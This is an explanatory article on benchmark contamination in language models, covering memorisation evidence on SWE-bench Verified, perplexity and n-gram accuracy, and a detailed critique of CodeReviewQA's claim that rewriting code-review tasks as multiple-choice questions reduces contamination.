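# Rewriting benchmarks as multiple-choice questions to reduce data contamination, and what it does to difficulty

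## Benchmark contamination and the idea of changing the question format

Benchmark contamination occurs when a language model's training data includes test items or text that reveals their answers. A language model is a program that learns to predict text by training on a very large body of text, much of it web pages and code. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that developers use to compare these models. Many benchmarks are public, so their contents can end up in the training data, and a high score may then reflect memory instead of ability.

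To address contamination, developers can keep a test secret, write a new one, or try to delete known items from the training data. They can also convert an existing open-ended task, in which the model must write its own answer (such as a bug fix or the solution to a mathematics problem), into a multiple-choice question with newly written options. This conversion is based on the idea that the model has not seen the material in that form.

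### How test items reach training data and raise scores

In *INFINI-GRAM MINI*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) indexed 46 terabytes of text, most of it from the web, and searched it for items from 24 benchmarks. They split each question into overlapping 50-character strings and called it dirty if at least 80% of the strings appeared in the text. In DCLM-baseline, a filtered web collection for training language models, 27.7% of the sampled questions from MMLU (a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects) were dirty, as were 32.6% of those from ARC-Challenge (school science). Newer tests tend to have little contamination at first and more in later web crawls. For example, the dirty share of GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, rose from 0.2% in DCLM-baseline to 5.5% in a crawl from early 2025.

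Benchmark questions mostly get into training data in ordinary ways. Some benchmarks took their questions from the web in the first place, quiz sites and other benchmarks copy items, and blogs and papers quote them as examples. The answer usually appears with the question. Among the dirty items in DCLM-baseline, 82.6% appeared with the correct answer in the benchmark's own format, and 10.9% appeared with no answer. The multiple-choice format does not in itself prevent this. One MMLU question, about the effects of lengthening a credit period from 30 to 60 days, is on a web page with its four original options and the letter of the right one. In *Estimating Contamination via Perplexity*, Li (2023) says that leaking the question and answer together is generally worse than leaking the question alone, because a model can memorise the pair, but that the question alone may also give some advantage.

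Searches for exact text can miss much of the contamination. Of 500 problems from SWE-bench, a test of software repair, Xu and colleagues found only one in the early 2025 crawl. Yet SWE-bench Verified, the version that developers quoted most in 2024 and 2025, has become the best-known current case of contamination. It consists of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. The model gets the issue text and the code from before the repair, and hidden tests check whether its change works. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026 and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The company had GPT-5 spend up to 15 turns per problem prompting three other models (from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) to reveal what they had memorized. For some tasks, all three reproduced the original human-written fix or exact details of the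 problem text. Google's Gemini 3 Flash needed only a task's identification number to produce the new line of code and its place in the file. The web search probably found so little because the fixes are in code repositories, which many developers use for training.

The effect of memorization on scores is clearest in tasks that nobody could reliably solve from the description. In one of them, the hidden tests require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the problem text does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows it recalling that the parameter arrived in about version 4.1 of the software. The model solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. OpenAI's case also rested on flaws in the benchmark. It audited 138 problems that an earlier model often failed and found material faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them.

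Anthropic kept the benchmark for a while but filtered it. In April 2026, it evaluated its model Claude Mythos Preview by having an automated auditor compare every submitted fix with the original and estimate the probability that the model had memorised it. Anthropic then dropped each problem whose fix any of the compared models appeared to have memorised. At the reference setting, this removed 8–15% of the problems in each of three SWE-bench variants and narrowed Mythos Preview's lead over the older Claude Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 percentage points. On the full Verified set, that lead was 13.1 points (93.9% against 80.8%). Anthropic concluded that memorisation does not explain the improvement, though it granted that Mythos Preview may have memorised some of the harder problems. This is largely compatible with OpenAI's complaint about what a score on this test means, because Anthropic was checking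 the difference between its own models, which can be real even where every score is somewhat too high.

Contamination also raises some scores more than others. Li cites earlier reports in which GPT-3 lost only 1–2% on the uncontaminated part of two benchmarks but 6% on the uncontaminated part of SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test. Such comparisons are rough because the leaked items may have been easier to begin with.

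### Perplexity and n-gram accuracy

Outsiders can rarely search a model's training data, so they look for traces of it in the model's predictions. A model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. At each position, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training raises the probabilities of the tokens that come next in the training text. A text that was in the training data, especially one that appeared often, should therefore get higher probabilities than a comparable text that was not. Researchers use two main measurements of this effect as memorisation signals, or signs that a model was trained on a text.

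Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token. For a sequence $X$ of $t$ tokens,

$$\mathrm{PPL}(X)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log p(x_i\mid x_{<i})\right)$$

where $p(x_i\mid x_{<i})$ is the probability that the model gives to token $x_i$ after reading everything before it.

Take an answer of four tokens, "return None if empty", and suppose that model A gives them the probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The natural logarithms are −0.69, −1.39, −0.69 and −1.39. Their average is −1.04, and exp(1.04) is about 2.83. Model A is as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose among 2.83 equally likely tokens at every step. Model B has trained on this very answer and gives 0.9, 0.8, 0.95 and 0.9. Its perplexity is about 1.13, close to the minimum of 1, which would mean certainty about every token. (Papers differ in the scale they use. Li reports the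 average itself, with logarithms to base 2 and no exponential, which would make model A's value 1.5 and model B's about 0.17.)

N-gram accuracy is the share of sampled starting points in a text from which the model reproduces the next $n$ tokens exactly. The measure comes from a 2024 study by Xu, Wang and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models*. They join question and answer into one text, pick five starting points at random, show the model everything before each point, and let it continue by always taking the most probable token. For $S$ items with $K$ starting points each,

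$$\text{n-gram accuracy}=\frac{1}{SK}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\sum_{j=1}^{K} I\left(\hat{g}_{s,j}=g_{s,j}\right)$$

where $g_{s,j}$ stands for the $n$ tokens that really follow starting point $j$ in item $s$, $\hat{g}_{s,j}$ for the model's continuation, and $I$ is 1 if the two are identical and 0 if not.

With $n=2$, the four-token answer has three possible starting points: before "return", before "None" and before "if". If model A's top choice was right for "return" and "if" but wrong for "None" and "empty", every pair contains a miss, and its 2-gram accuracy is 0 out of 3. Model B gave each correct token more than half of the probability, so each was its top choice, and it scores 3 out of 3. The two measures are linked because the probability of an n-gram is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A run of five tokens has a probability of 0.59 at 0.9 per token, but only 0.03 at 0.5 per token.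 Long exact matches therefore look suspicious, since a model that had learned only the style of a test would seldom reproduce five tokens in a row exactly, let alone do so repeatedly.

Neither number means much alone, since simple or formulaic text is easy for any model to predict. Li compares a benchmark's perplexity with that of two other sets of texts with the same source, format and length: one that the model has probably trained on, and one from after the model's release. Xu and colleagues have ChatGPT paraphrase the benchmark and measure the drop from the original to the paraphrase. In their worked example, a model predicts 38.47% of 5-grams correctly on the original and 21.52% on the paraphrase, a relative fall of 44%. They compare this fall between a benchmark's training questions, which developers may legitimately use, and its test questions. They also check individual questions.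 The small model Qwen-1.8B predicted all five sampled 5-grams correctly in 223 training questions from GSM8K, and in 25 test questions from MATH, a set of competition problems. It is less settled what such a drop can show when questions are changed to a new format rather than paraphrased.

### Multiple-choice items and three ways to score them

A multiple-choice item consists of a question, a correct option and some wrong options, which test writers call distractors. One item from ARC-Easy, a school science test, asks for the best unit for the distance between the Milky Way and other galaxies. The correct option is the light-year, and the distractors are the metre, the kilometre and the astronomical unit. Much of the difficulty depends on the distractors. Replacing "astronomical unit" with "kilogram" makes the item easier without changing the question.

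One way to score a model is by the probability of the option letter. The prompt contains the question and the labelled options and ends where the answer should come. The evaluator takes whichever of A, B, C and D has the highest probability as the next token as the model's choice.

Alternatively, the evaluator can leave the list out, put each option's text after the question, and compute the probability the model gives it. The result can depend on how many tokens each option has. For example, if "kilometre" is one token with a probability of 0.2 and "light-year" is three tokens with 0.5 each, the total probability of "light-year" is only 0.125. "Kilometre" therefore scores higher on total probability, but "light-year" scores higher on the average per token, so evaluators have to say which rule they use.

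The model can also write its answer, often after some reasoning, and a program then extracts the letter. This method doesn't need access to probabilities, which many commercial models do not expose, but the program may mark a correct answer wrong if it is in an unexpected form. Under all three methods, blind guessing among four options scores 25% on average, compared with close to zero on most open-ended tasks.

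The scoring method matters for contamination too. Training on a leaked answer raises the probability of that answer's text after the question, and the text-based method compares these probabilities across the options. Scoring by letter instead depends on which option letter the model picks, and the leaked item had no option letters, at least if it was open-ended.

### The case for conversion

Suppose a model has trained on a leaked coding task, a bug report followed by its fix. That training most directly strengthens the model's ability to predict the fix from the report. The multiple-choice version shows the report with four candidate fixes and asks for a letter. The wrong options and the position of the correct one are new, so no earlier leak can have taught the model the letter, and it can't answer by reciting its training data. CodeReviewQA, a benchmark that turns a code-editing task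 into multiple-choice questions, relies on this argument.

Converting old tests to multiple choice also has practical advantages, because new tests are expensive and not always sound. OpenAI says that having experts write tests privately is resource-intensive but increasingly necessary. The company first recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified, but OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* retracted that advice after an audit estimated that about 30% of Pro's tasks were broken. Some developers still write tests from scratch. The 113 tasks in the coding test DeepSWE were newly written to avoid contamination, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1. But when equivalent new questions are hard to produce, an old test may fall out of use. Anthropic left out its results on MMMU-Pro, a test with images, because many of the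 images were in the training data and few of the questions allowed variants of similar difficulty. Conversion would let evaluators keep using material that took years to collect. It would also avoid the hidden tests that reject working code, since a letter is easy to grade.

The weakness of conversion is that the old answer usually remains as the correct option. A model that cannot recite a fix may still recognise it among three unfamiliar options, and the new format requires only recognition. How well conversion works depends largely on what the model retained from the leak. If it memorised a string of tokens that it recalls only when given the original wording, conversion should work well. If it learned to associate this bug with this repair, the rewrite may even help the model by showing it the remembered answer.

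A lower memorisation signal after conversion therefore does not show that the unfair advantage has shrunk. It is easy to check whether the signal falls by computing one model's perplexity and n-gram accuracy on the old and new versions. Measuring the advantage requires comparing the scores of two models that differ only in whether they saw the original test. Suppose the unexposed model scores 40% on the open-ended test and the exposed model 70%, and that after conversion they score 60% and 85%. The advantage would have fallen only from 30 points to 25, even if the new text looked entirely unfamiliar by both measures.

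Even without contamination, the converted test may not measure the same thing as the original. The unexposed model's rise from 40% to 60% could come from guessing, from weak distractors, or from choosing a fix being easier than writing one. Testing this requires giving the same questions in both formats to a clean model, one known not to have seen the test (or made so as far as possible), and checking whether it gets the same items right. A quiz on an unrelated subject would remove both the signal and the advantage, and would not measure whether the model can repair software.

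## CodeReviewQA: what was rewritten and what the measurements showed

In *CodeReviewQA*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025) explicitly claim that converting a benchmark to multiple-choice questions reduces the effects of contamination, and support the claim with measurements. They converted 900 code reviews from public GitHub projects and tested 72 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on both formats. For two large models, they also computed perplexity and 5-gram accuracy before and after the rewrite. The figures below come from the version of 31 May 2025. The paper was published that July in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics, with the same numbers of reviews, programming languages and models in its abstract.

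### The original task

In a code review, one developer submits a change and another comments on it. In the open-ended task, automated code refinement, a model is given the submitted code and the comment and must write the revised code. It gets credit only if its output exactly matches the human developer's revision.

Most of the reviews come from CodeReview-New, a 2024 dataset of 9,367 examples in the nine chosen languages. Its reviews date from after 1 January 2022, and its projects are among the most starred on GitHub. Lin and colleagues discarded comments that were unclear, that the developer had ignored, or that asked for no change. They also discarded comments that already contained the new code, concerned only formatting, or made sense only with code from elsewhere in the project. They kept 13% and stopped at 100 reviews per language, filling gaps in C, JavaScript and Ruby with reviews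 from 2021. The tested models came out between 2023 and March 2025, so their developers could have trained them on any of these reviews, but nobody outside those companies knows which ones they used.

### One review, three questions

One of the reviews concerns a Python file in which a line builds a list of version numbers from a range:

`PYTHON_VERSIONS = [f"3.{v}" for v in range(7, 11)]`

This produces versions 3.7 to 3.10. The reviewer would prefer to see the versions written out, wonders whether they could come from a configuration file, and suggests testing 3.11 too. The developer replaces the range with a written-out list from "3.7" to "3.11". In the original format, the model has to produce that new line and leave the rest of the snippet unchanged.

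The converted version splits this into three questions. The change-type question is whether the reviewer wants the developer to only add lines, only delete lines, or modify the code, and the answer is "modify". The location question is which line the reviewer wants modified. The options are lines 1, 2, 4 and 6, and the correct answer is line 4. The revision question is which of four edits the reviewer is requesting, with each edit shown as the old line and its replacement.

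Each question after the first reveals the answer to the one before it. The location question specifies that the task is to modify code, and every option in the revision question changes the correct line. Lin and colleagues designed the questions this way so that a mistake about the type of change would not lower the other two scores. As a result, a model can do well on the revision question without being able to find the place that needs changing. Reviews that ask only for a deletion (144 of the 900) have no revision question, because the only step left after locating the lines is to delete them.

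The three questions differ in how much of the old answer they keep. A model that memorised the developer's revision would still have to work out an answer like "line number 4" from the remembered code. In the revision question, however, the remembered code is one of the options.

### Easy and hard distractors

The location and revision questions each come in an easy and a hard version with different distractors. For the location question, the difference lies in how far the sets of line numbers overlap. The measure is the Jaccard similarity, the number of lines that two sets share divided by the number of lines in either:

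$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

In another review, the developer changed lines 5, 6 and 8. The easy distractors are lines 1, 2, 3; lines 4, 7, 9; and lines 9, 10, 11. None shares a line with the right answer, so a model that recognises any one of the three changed lines can pick it. The hard distractors are lines 1, 5, 6; lines 3, 5, 6; and lines 3, 5, 8. Each shares two lines with the right answer, out of four distinct lines between them, for a similarity of 0.5, so the model has to get every line right. All options have three lines, so a model can't use length to find the answer.

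This scheme can't vary the difficulty when only a single line changes, because any two different single lines have a similarity of 0. Among the 721 reviews that ask for a modification, the median number of changed lines is one. So for well over a third of the benchmark, the easy and hard location questions differ only in which unrelated lines the sampling happened to pick. That may be why the scores on the two versions are often close.

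The distractors for the revision question come from a second language model, Codestral-22B. The procedure starts from the developer's real revision and splits the changed lines into code elements such as names, operators and strings. Codestral then reads the submitted code, the comment and the revision, and gives a probability for each token. The average surprisal of an element $e$ with $|e|$ tokens is

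$$\bar{s}(e)=-\frac{1}{|e|}\sum_{x_t\in e}\log_2 p(x_t\mid \text{code},\ \text{comment},\ x_{<t})$$

An element of two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.125 has surprisals of 1 and 3 bits, which average 2 bits. The procedure masks the element with the highest average and has Codestral fill the gap until it has produced six different wrong versions. It ranks these by the cosine similarity between their embeddings (the lists of numbers Codestral uses to represent text) and the embedding of the real revision. The three least similar become the easy distractors and the three most similar become the hard ones. Lin and colleagues then checked by hand that each distractor differs in meaning from the right answer.

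Masking the most surprising element is meant to produce mistakes that a model might plausibly make, but many of the fillings are odd because Lin and colleagues set Codestral's temperature to 3.5 to get varied candidates. Temperature $T$ raises each probability to the power $1/T$ before rescaling, which flattens the differences. At 3.5, a token that was 900 times less likely than another becomes only about seven times less likely to be drawn. In the review about lines 5, 6 and 8, the masked element was the module name `iree_artifacts`. The easy distractors replace it with `struct_lucule`, `assertTrue_localhost` and `indexChat_retry`, and the hard ones with `View_DEF`, `develop_weight` and `register_access`. Since every option also displays the old line, which contains `iree_artifacts`, a reader can find the right answer by looking for the name that stayed the same.

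The Python item has a similar weakness. Its three distractors contain the same written-out list as the correct option, but replace the equals sign with `>=`, `<=` or `!=`. Each compares the list with a variable that does not exist yet, which would stop the program with an error, so a competent programmer could choose the right option without reading the reviewer's comment. Other items do depend on the comment. In a C# example that Lin and colleagues held out for prompts, the reviewer objects that a list named `FutureTerms` does not hold future terms, and one of the four options only changes the first letter of the name to lower case.

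### Order-invariant accuracy

Lin and colleagues prompt the model for a letter only and read its answer from the next-token probabilities. They repeat this for every possible order of the options, giving 24 orders for a question with four options and 6 for the change-type question, which has three. Order-invariant accuracy is the share of questions for which the model picks the right option in every order.

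The purpose is to rule out lucky guesses. With $N$ options, Lin and colleagues put the probability of guessing right every time at

$$\left(\frac{1}{N}\right)^{N!}$$

For three options this is $(1/3)^6$, or about 0.14%. For four it is $(1/4)^{24}$, about 4 in a million billion.

These figures assume that the model makes a fresh, independent guess for each order, which is not how models usually go wrong. One that always answers "A" is right in exactly 6 of the 24 orders and fails every question, so the scoring catches it. But suppose that a model consistently prefers one option for a bad reason, such as an unusual name in it. It will choose that option wherever it stands, and if the reason has nothing to do with correctness it will pass about a quarter of the questions. Order-invariant accuracy removes the credit for favouring a letter or position and leaves the credit for a shallow preference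 about content. (Scores from a single order need the more familiar correction for guessing.)

The scoring is also strict. If a model were right 99% of the time in each of the 24 orders, and its errors were independent, it would pass $0.99^{24}$, or 79%, of the questions. At 95% it would pass 29%, and at 90% only 8%. Real errors cluster on particular questions, so a model would fail fewer questions than this, but one that is usually right can still get a low score.

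Lin and colleagues therefore also report the proportion of plurality agreement. For each question, they find the option the model chose most often, right or wrong, and compute the share of answer orders in which the model chose it. They then average these shares over all questions. A model whose choice never depends on the order gets 100%, and one that always answers "A" gets 25%, the lowest possible value with four options.

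### Scores before and after conversion

The table gives results in percent for five of the 72 models, all tuned to follow instructions. The first column of figures shows exact match on the open-ended task, and the others show order-invariant accuracy.

| Model | Writing the revision | Revision, easy | Revision, hard | Location, easy | Location, hard | Change type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 30.3 | 12.2 | 8.0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 77.7 |
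| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 46.6 | 65.5 | 56.2 | 46.7 | 37.3 | 73.9 |
| phi-4 (14.7B) | 37.1 | 84.4 | 77.5 | 50.9 | 44.8 | 76.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 50.3 | 84.2 | 76.7 | 74.7 | 69.0 | 68.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 48.7 | 97.1 | 90.9 | 64.2 | 58.3 | 79.8 |

Converting the task to multiple choice made it much easier for some models and harder for others. Qwen2.5-72B wrote the exact revision for 48.7% of the reviews and identified it for 97.1% on the easy version and 90.9% on the hard version. The 3B model from the same family fell from 30.3% to 12.2% and 8.0%. The models' ranking also changed. Phi-4 was nearly ten points behind Qwen2.5-Coder-14B at writing revisions but 19 points ahead at choosing them on the easy version.

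The rise from 48.7% to 97.1% overstates how much easier it is to choose a repair than to write one, because exact match scoring counts some good answers as wrong. In the Python item, a list with single quotation marks would be marked wrong even though it would work just as well as the developer's. Code that reads the versions from the configuration file, as the reviewer had suggested, would also be marked wrong. Qwen2.5-72B probably gave good answers to some of the 51.3% of reviews it was counted as failing. The two percentages also cover different reviews, because the revision question leaves out the 144 deletions.

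The revision question, however, tests less than its name suggests. The options already show where the change goes and, in the examples above, what it should look like apart from one damaged element. Models can exploit such differences between right and wrong options. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) found that a small model trained to pick the answer from the options alone reached 93% on one popular test. Lin and colleagues describe the 97.1% score fairly cautiously, as identifying the correct revision "under a drastically reduced solution space". They suggest replacing Codestral with a newer model when the questions become too easy, and a score of 97.1% already left later models little room to improve.

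The location question is much harder. Qwen2.5-72B scored 58.3% on the hard version, more than 30 points below its score on the hard revision question. The model often has to match a reviewer's "this" or "these" to particular lines, and the options do not help much. Of the three questions, this one seems the best test of whether the model understood the comment.

On the change-type question, scores hardly improve with model size. Llama-3.2-3B got 78.8% and Qwen2.5-72B, with more than 20 times as many parameters, got 79.8%. Since 721 of the 900 reviews ask for a modification, a program that always chose "modify the code" would score 80.1%, however the options are ordered. None of the 72 models beat that. This is a simpler explanation for the flat scores than the one Lin and colleagues give, which is a fundamental limit on how well models can do the whole task. The best model, codegemma-1.1-7b,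 scored 79.9%, and falcon-11B scored 79.6% here but 0.1% on the easy location question. A high score on the change-type question is therefore no sign of comprehension, and a model whose answers vary with the review may score lower than one that always gives the same answer.

### Exact revisions from models that failed the questions

Lin and colleagues also use the questions to look for memorisation in individual models. They reason that a model which can write the developer's exact revision must have understood the review, and should then answer all the questions about it correctly. But five models often failed at least one question about reviews for which they had written the exact revision, from 49.0% of those reviews for Llama-3.1-70B to 99.6% for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B. Lin and colleagues write that this suggests "prior exposure and rote memorisation".

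The figures do not show that these revisions were memorised, though some may well have been. The most useful comparison is with the reviews for which the same model did not write the exact revision. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B failed at least one question on 99.8% of those reviews, and on 99.6% of the reviews where it did write it. Both rates are high because it scored only 1.8% on the location question. Llama-3.1-70B failed at least one question on 76.5% of the reviews it got wrong and 49.0% of those it got right. It thus answered the questions better where its revision was exact, as one would expect if many of its exact revisions came from understanding or from easier reviews.

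The trend with model size is also the opposite of what memorisation would predict. The share of successes with a failed question fell steadily as the models grew, but larger models generally memorise more of their training data. Lin and colleagues chose very large models for their contamination measurements for this reason. If a failed question meant that the model had memorised the revision, the 3B model would have memorised nearly all of its successes and the 70B model at most half.

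Strict scoring could produce most of these failures without any memorisation. To get one review fully right, a model has to answer correctly 102 times: under 6 orderings of the answer options for the change-type question, and under 24 orderings for each of the two location and two revision questions. If it were right 99% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get only 36% of the reviews fully right.

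Llama-3.1-70B failed the change-type question on 31.6% of all reviews and on 37.4% of those where its revision did not match. It must therefore have failed the question on about 26% of those where its revision did match, which is more than half of the 49.0% of successes that Lin and colleagues find suspicious. The distinction it missed is partly a matter of wording. For example, a request to add 3.11 to a list is an addition in ordinary speech, but it counts as a modification here because an existing line changes.

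The smaller models probably struggle mainly with the order of the options. On the easy location question, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B chose its most frequent answer in only 49.6% of the orders on average. With four options, that figure can't be lower than 25% for any single question, so the model can have given the same answer in all 24 orders on at most a third of the questions. It could not have passed more than that third, even if all those answers were correct.

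Language models are known to show such instability on multiple-choice tests. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) traced it mainly to a built-in preference for certain option letters and partly to a preference for certain positions. In *A Study on Large Language Models' Limitations in Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2024), which tested small models, half of the models answered "A" to most or all questions. The problem still existed when CodeReviewQA was published. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) moved the correct answer through all four positions and found that some models avoided D.

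Lin and colleagues anticipated this objection and included only models with good results on other multiple-choice tests and with agreement well above chance. The second condition is weak, because an agreement of 49.6% is well above the 25% expected by chance but still means that the answer changes in half of the orders. CodeReviewQA may add to the problem by reading answers from the probabilities of the first token. *Look at the Text* (2024) points out that earlier work on order bias also looked only at these probabilities, and argues that the answers instruction-tuned models write out are more robust.

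In the one case Lin and colleagues tried, having Llama-3.1-70B reason step by step before answering lowered its score on the easy revision question from 84.2% to 66.6%. Two worked examples in the prompt lowered that score further, to 57.3%, but raised the model's change-type score from 68.4% to 76.9%. Whether a revision counts as memorised therefore depends a good deal on the prompt, even though the prompt should make no difference to what the model saw in training.

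The reasoning also assumes that recognising an answer is never harder than producing it. For models up to 2024, this was often false. *SELF-[IN]CORRECT* (2024) had models choose among several answers they had generated. On TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, LLaMA-2 7B scored 37.1% when generating and 20.2% when choosing, partly because a quarter of its choices were in an invalid form. More recent models may be different. In *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, all the reasoning models (which work through a problem in writing before they answer) could reject their own wrong answers when these were used as distractors. The assumption is therefore more plausible for current models than for most of those Lin and colleagues tested. The few reasoning models they tested had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning.

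A more direct check would have tested whether 5-gram accuracy was higher for the suspicious revisions than for the rest, but Lin and colleagues measured memorisation signals only for whole benchmarks.

### Perplexity and 5-gram accuracy before and after

Those measurements used the base versions of Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, which have not been trained to follow instructions and simply continue a text. In the original format, the text consists of the submitted code, the comment and the developer's revision. In the converted format, it consists of the question, with the same code and comment, and the answer options. The 5-gram accuracy measurement followed the method of Xu, Wang and colleagues. The same measurements were run on CodeReview-New and on CodeReviewer, an older, widely used benchmark for the same task.

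| Benchmark and format | Llama-3.1-70B: perplexity | Llama-3.1-70B: 5-gram accuracy | Qwen2.5-72B: perplexity | Qwen2.5-72B: 5-gram accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeReviewer, original | 4.1 | 28.1% | 3.6 | 30.7% |
| CodeReview-New, original | 4.4 | 40.3% | 3.9 | 42.6% |
| CodeReviewQA, original | 4.5 | 40.3% | 4.1 | 42.0% |
| CodeReviewQA, multiple choice | 6.0 | 25.1% | 5.4 | 26.8% |

After conversion, perplexity rose by about a third and 5-gram accuracy fell by more than a third in both models, which come from different companies. Both changes indicate less memorisation. Selecting the 900 reviews had made almost no difference (second and third rows), so the changes come from the rewrite. Lin and colleagues conclude that conversion mitigates contamination and makes old reviews usable again.

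The table shows only that the new text is less predictable. This may have nothing to do with memory, since a list of answer options is a different kind of text from revised code. Lin and colleagues also give only one figure per model for all the converted questions combined. Separate figures would have shown whether the signals fell as much on the revision question, which, unlike the other two, contains the developer's code.

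The CodeReviewer row is harder to explain because its two signals conflict. Its perplexity is the lowest in the table, which would suggest the most contamination, but its 5-gram accuracy is about 12 points below that of the newer reviews, which would suggest much less. Judged by 5-gram accuracy, the old benchmark in its original format looks almost as unfamiliar as the converted questions (28.1% against 25.1% for Llama).

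Lin and colleagues suggest that the age of the reviews is responsible. The older ones may have appeared often in the training data, which would make reviews like them more predictable and lower their perplexity. If they were largely absent from the last stages of training, the models would have memorized fewer of them word for word than of the newer reviews, which would be less typical but seen more recently. This is possible but can't be checked, because neither company has disclosed which reviews it used or when. The two collections also differ in their projects and mix of languages, and either difference could affect how predictable the code is. If the explanation is right, it also complicates the main result, because perplexity and 5-gram accuracy would then respond to different things, and one could be low even if the models had heavy exposure to the test.

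The most important limit, which Lin and colleagues acknowledge, is that conversion reduces only what they call surface-level contamination. This kind of contamination helps a model when it is given an example in its original form and has to predict the next token. The code and the comment are unchanged, so a model can still use what it learned about their meaning. They know of no complete remedy except collecting new reviews or using private projects, and they doubt that either is practical on a large scale.

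CodeReviewQA argues that the converted test is still worth having, since a model that can apply what it learned from a review to new questions about it has done more than memorise. That is fair for a single model, but it doesn't help with comparing two models when only one of them trained on the reviews, since that model may still recognise the repair.

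## What perplexity and n-gram accuracy can show after a rewrite

Rewriting a test does not change what a model has memorized. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B had the same parameters when Lin and colleagues measured them on the original code reviews and on the multiple-choice questions. Without further comparisons, perplexity and n-gram accuracy can't show whether the new text draws less on memorized material or is just harder to predict.

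### Averages over old and new text

Both measures are averages over a whole sequence. Both formats contain the code and the comment, followed by the revision in the original and the answer options in the multiple-choice version. Because these models process text from left to right, the options can't affect how well a model predicts the code and comment before them, though the instructions at the top differ between the formats and could have a small effect. If a model has memorized a comment, it still predicts it well in the multiple-choice version, but unfamiliar options make both averages worse.

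The following numbers are an illustration, not a measurement. Suppose that 60% of the tokens in the converted questions carry over from the original, and that Qwen2.5-72B predicts them exactly as well as it predicted the original text, with a perplexity of 4.1 and a 5-gram accuracy of 42%. Suppose also that the other 40% is new text with a perplexity of about 8.2 and an accuracy of 4%. Perplexity averages on a logarithmic scale and accuracy on an ordinary one, so the totals are

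$$\exp(0.6\ln 4.1+0.4\ln 8.2)\approx 5.4$$

$$0.6\times 42\%+0.4\times 4\%=26.8\%$$

These are the figures Lin and colleagues reported for Qwen after conversion. The added text could therefore account for the whole change, without any loss of memorization.

This explanation is sufficient only if the carried-over text makes up at most about 64% of the tokens. Above that share, some of the old text must have become less predictable too. For example, if 70% of the tokens carried over at 42% accuracy, they alone would contribute 29.4 points, which is more than the reported total. Separate figures for the old text and the options would show whether the old text became less predictable, and they would take almost no extra computation because the model already computes a probability for every token.

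### Copying from the context

Conversion also changes how much of the text a model can copy from what it has just read, though this second explanation is an inference from the structure of the task. In the original format, the revision comes after the code it revises and mostly repeats it. In the Python review about version numbers, for example, the developer changed only one line of the snippet. A model that has never seen the review can predict most of the revised snippet by copying, and perplexity and n-gram accuracy both count that as successful prediction.

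Two older studies indicate that when a model is asked to revise code, a large part of the answer is already in the prompt. *Automating Code Review Activities by Large-Scale Pre-training* (2022), which introduced the CodeReviewer benchmark, included a baseline that returns the submitted code unchanged. It never matches the developer's revision exactly, but its BLEU score is 58.75. BLEU measures, on a scale from 0 to 100, how many sequences of one to four tokens a text shares with a reference. In *Program Repair with Minimal Edits Using CodeT5* (2023), the same baseline scored 90.80 on faulty programs, again with no exact matches, and beat a trained neural network that scored 88.67. These scores don't translate directly into 5-gram accuracy.

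The multiple-choice questions also repeat text. Each option in the revision question shows the old line again, and the four replacements are nearly identical. However, the location question offers only line numbers, and the change-type question offers three stock phrases. There is no reason to expect the same amount of copying in both formats.

A second illustration shows how large this effect could be in a clean model, one with no memory of the review. The review has 100 tokens of submitted code, 30 of comment and 100 of revision. The model's 5-gram accuracy is 20% on the code, 5% on the comment and, because of copying, 75% on the revision, for an average of about 42%. If 100 tokens of question and options replace the revision, and the model predicts them with 40% accuracy, the average falls to about 27%, much like Qwen's.

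Xu and colleagues computed perplexity only on the answer part of each item, because developers do not always train a model to predict the question. Lin and colleagues included the prompt. Leaving out the prompt would reduce the averaging problem but not the copying, since the revision itself repeats earlier text. Measuring only the tokens that the developer changed would be better.

Even long exact matches do not prove that a model trained on a text. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch and collected 50-token passages that the models completed exactly when given the first half. They then deleted every exact copy of these passages from the training data and trained again. The new models still completed about 40% of the passages, mostly because near-duplicates or shorter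 fragments remained in the data or because the passages followed a simple pattern such as counting. When Liu and colleagues also deleted partial matches, the models completed only about 1%. An exact match of 25 tokens is therefore good evidence that the model trained on something very similar, though not necessarily that text. A match of five tokens is much weaker evidence, especially in code.

### Comparisons with similar text

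Earlier methods dealt with these problems by comparing a benchmark with other text of the same kind. Li compared the Wikipedia passages in three reading-comprehension tests with two sets of Wikipedia articles, one from the period of the models' training data and one created in June and July 2023, after the models' release. Li cut all the articles to about the length of the benchmark passages (107 words). GPT-3 and the larger LLaMA models predicted the benchmark passages clearly better than the new articles. The comparison left out the tests' questions and answers because Li couldn't find new ones to match.

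Li says that a multiple-choice test should be compared with texts that also consist of a question, choices and an answer. Comparing an open-ended task with its multiple-choice version deliberately breaks this rule, because the format is what has changed.

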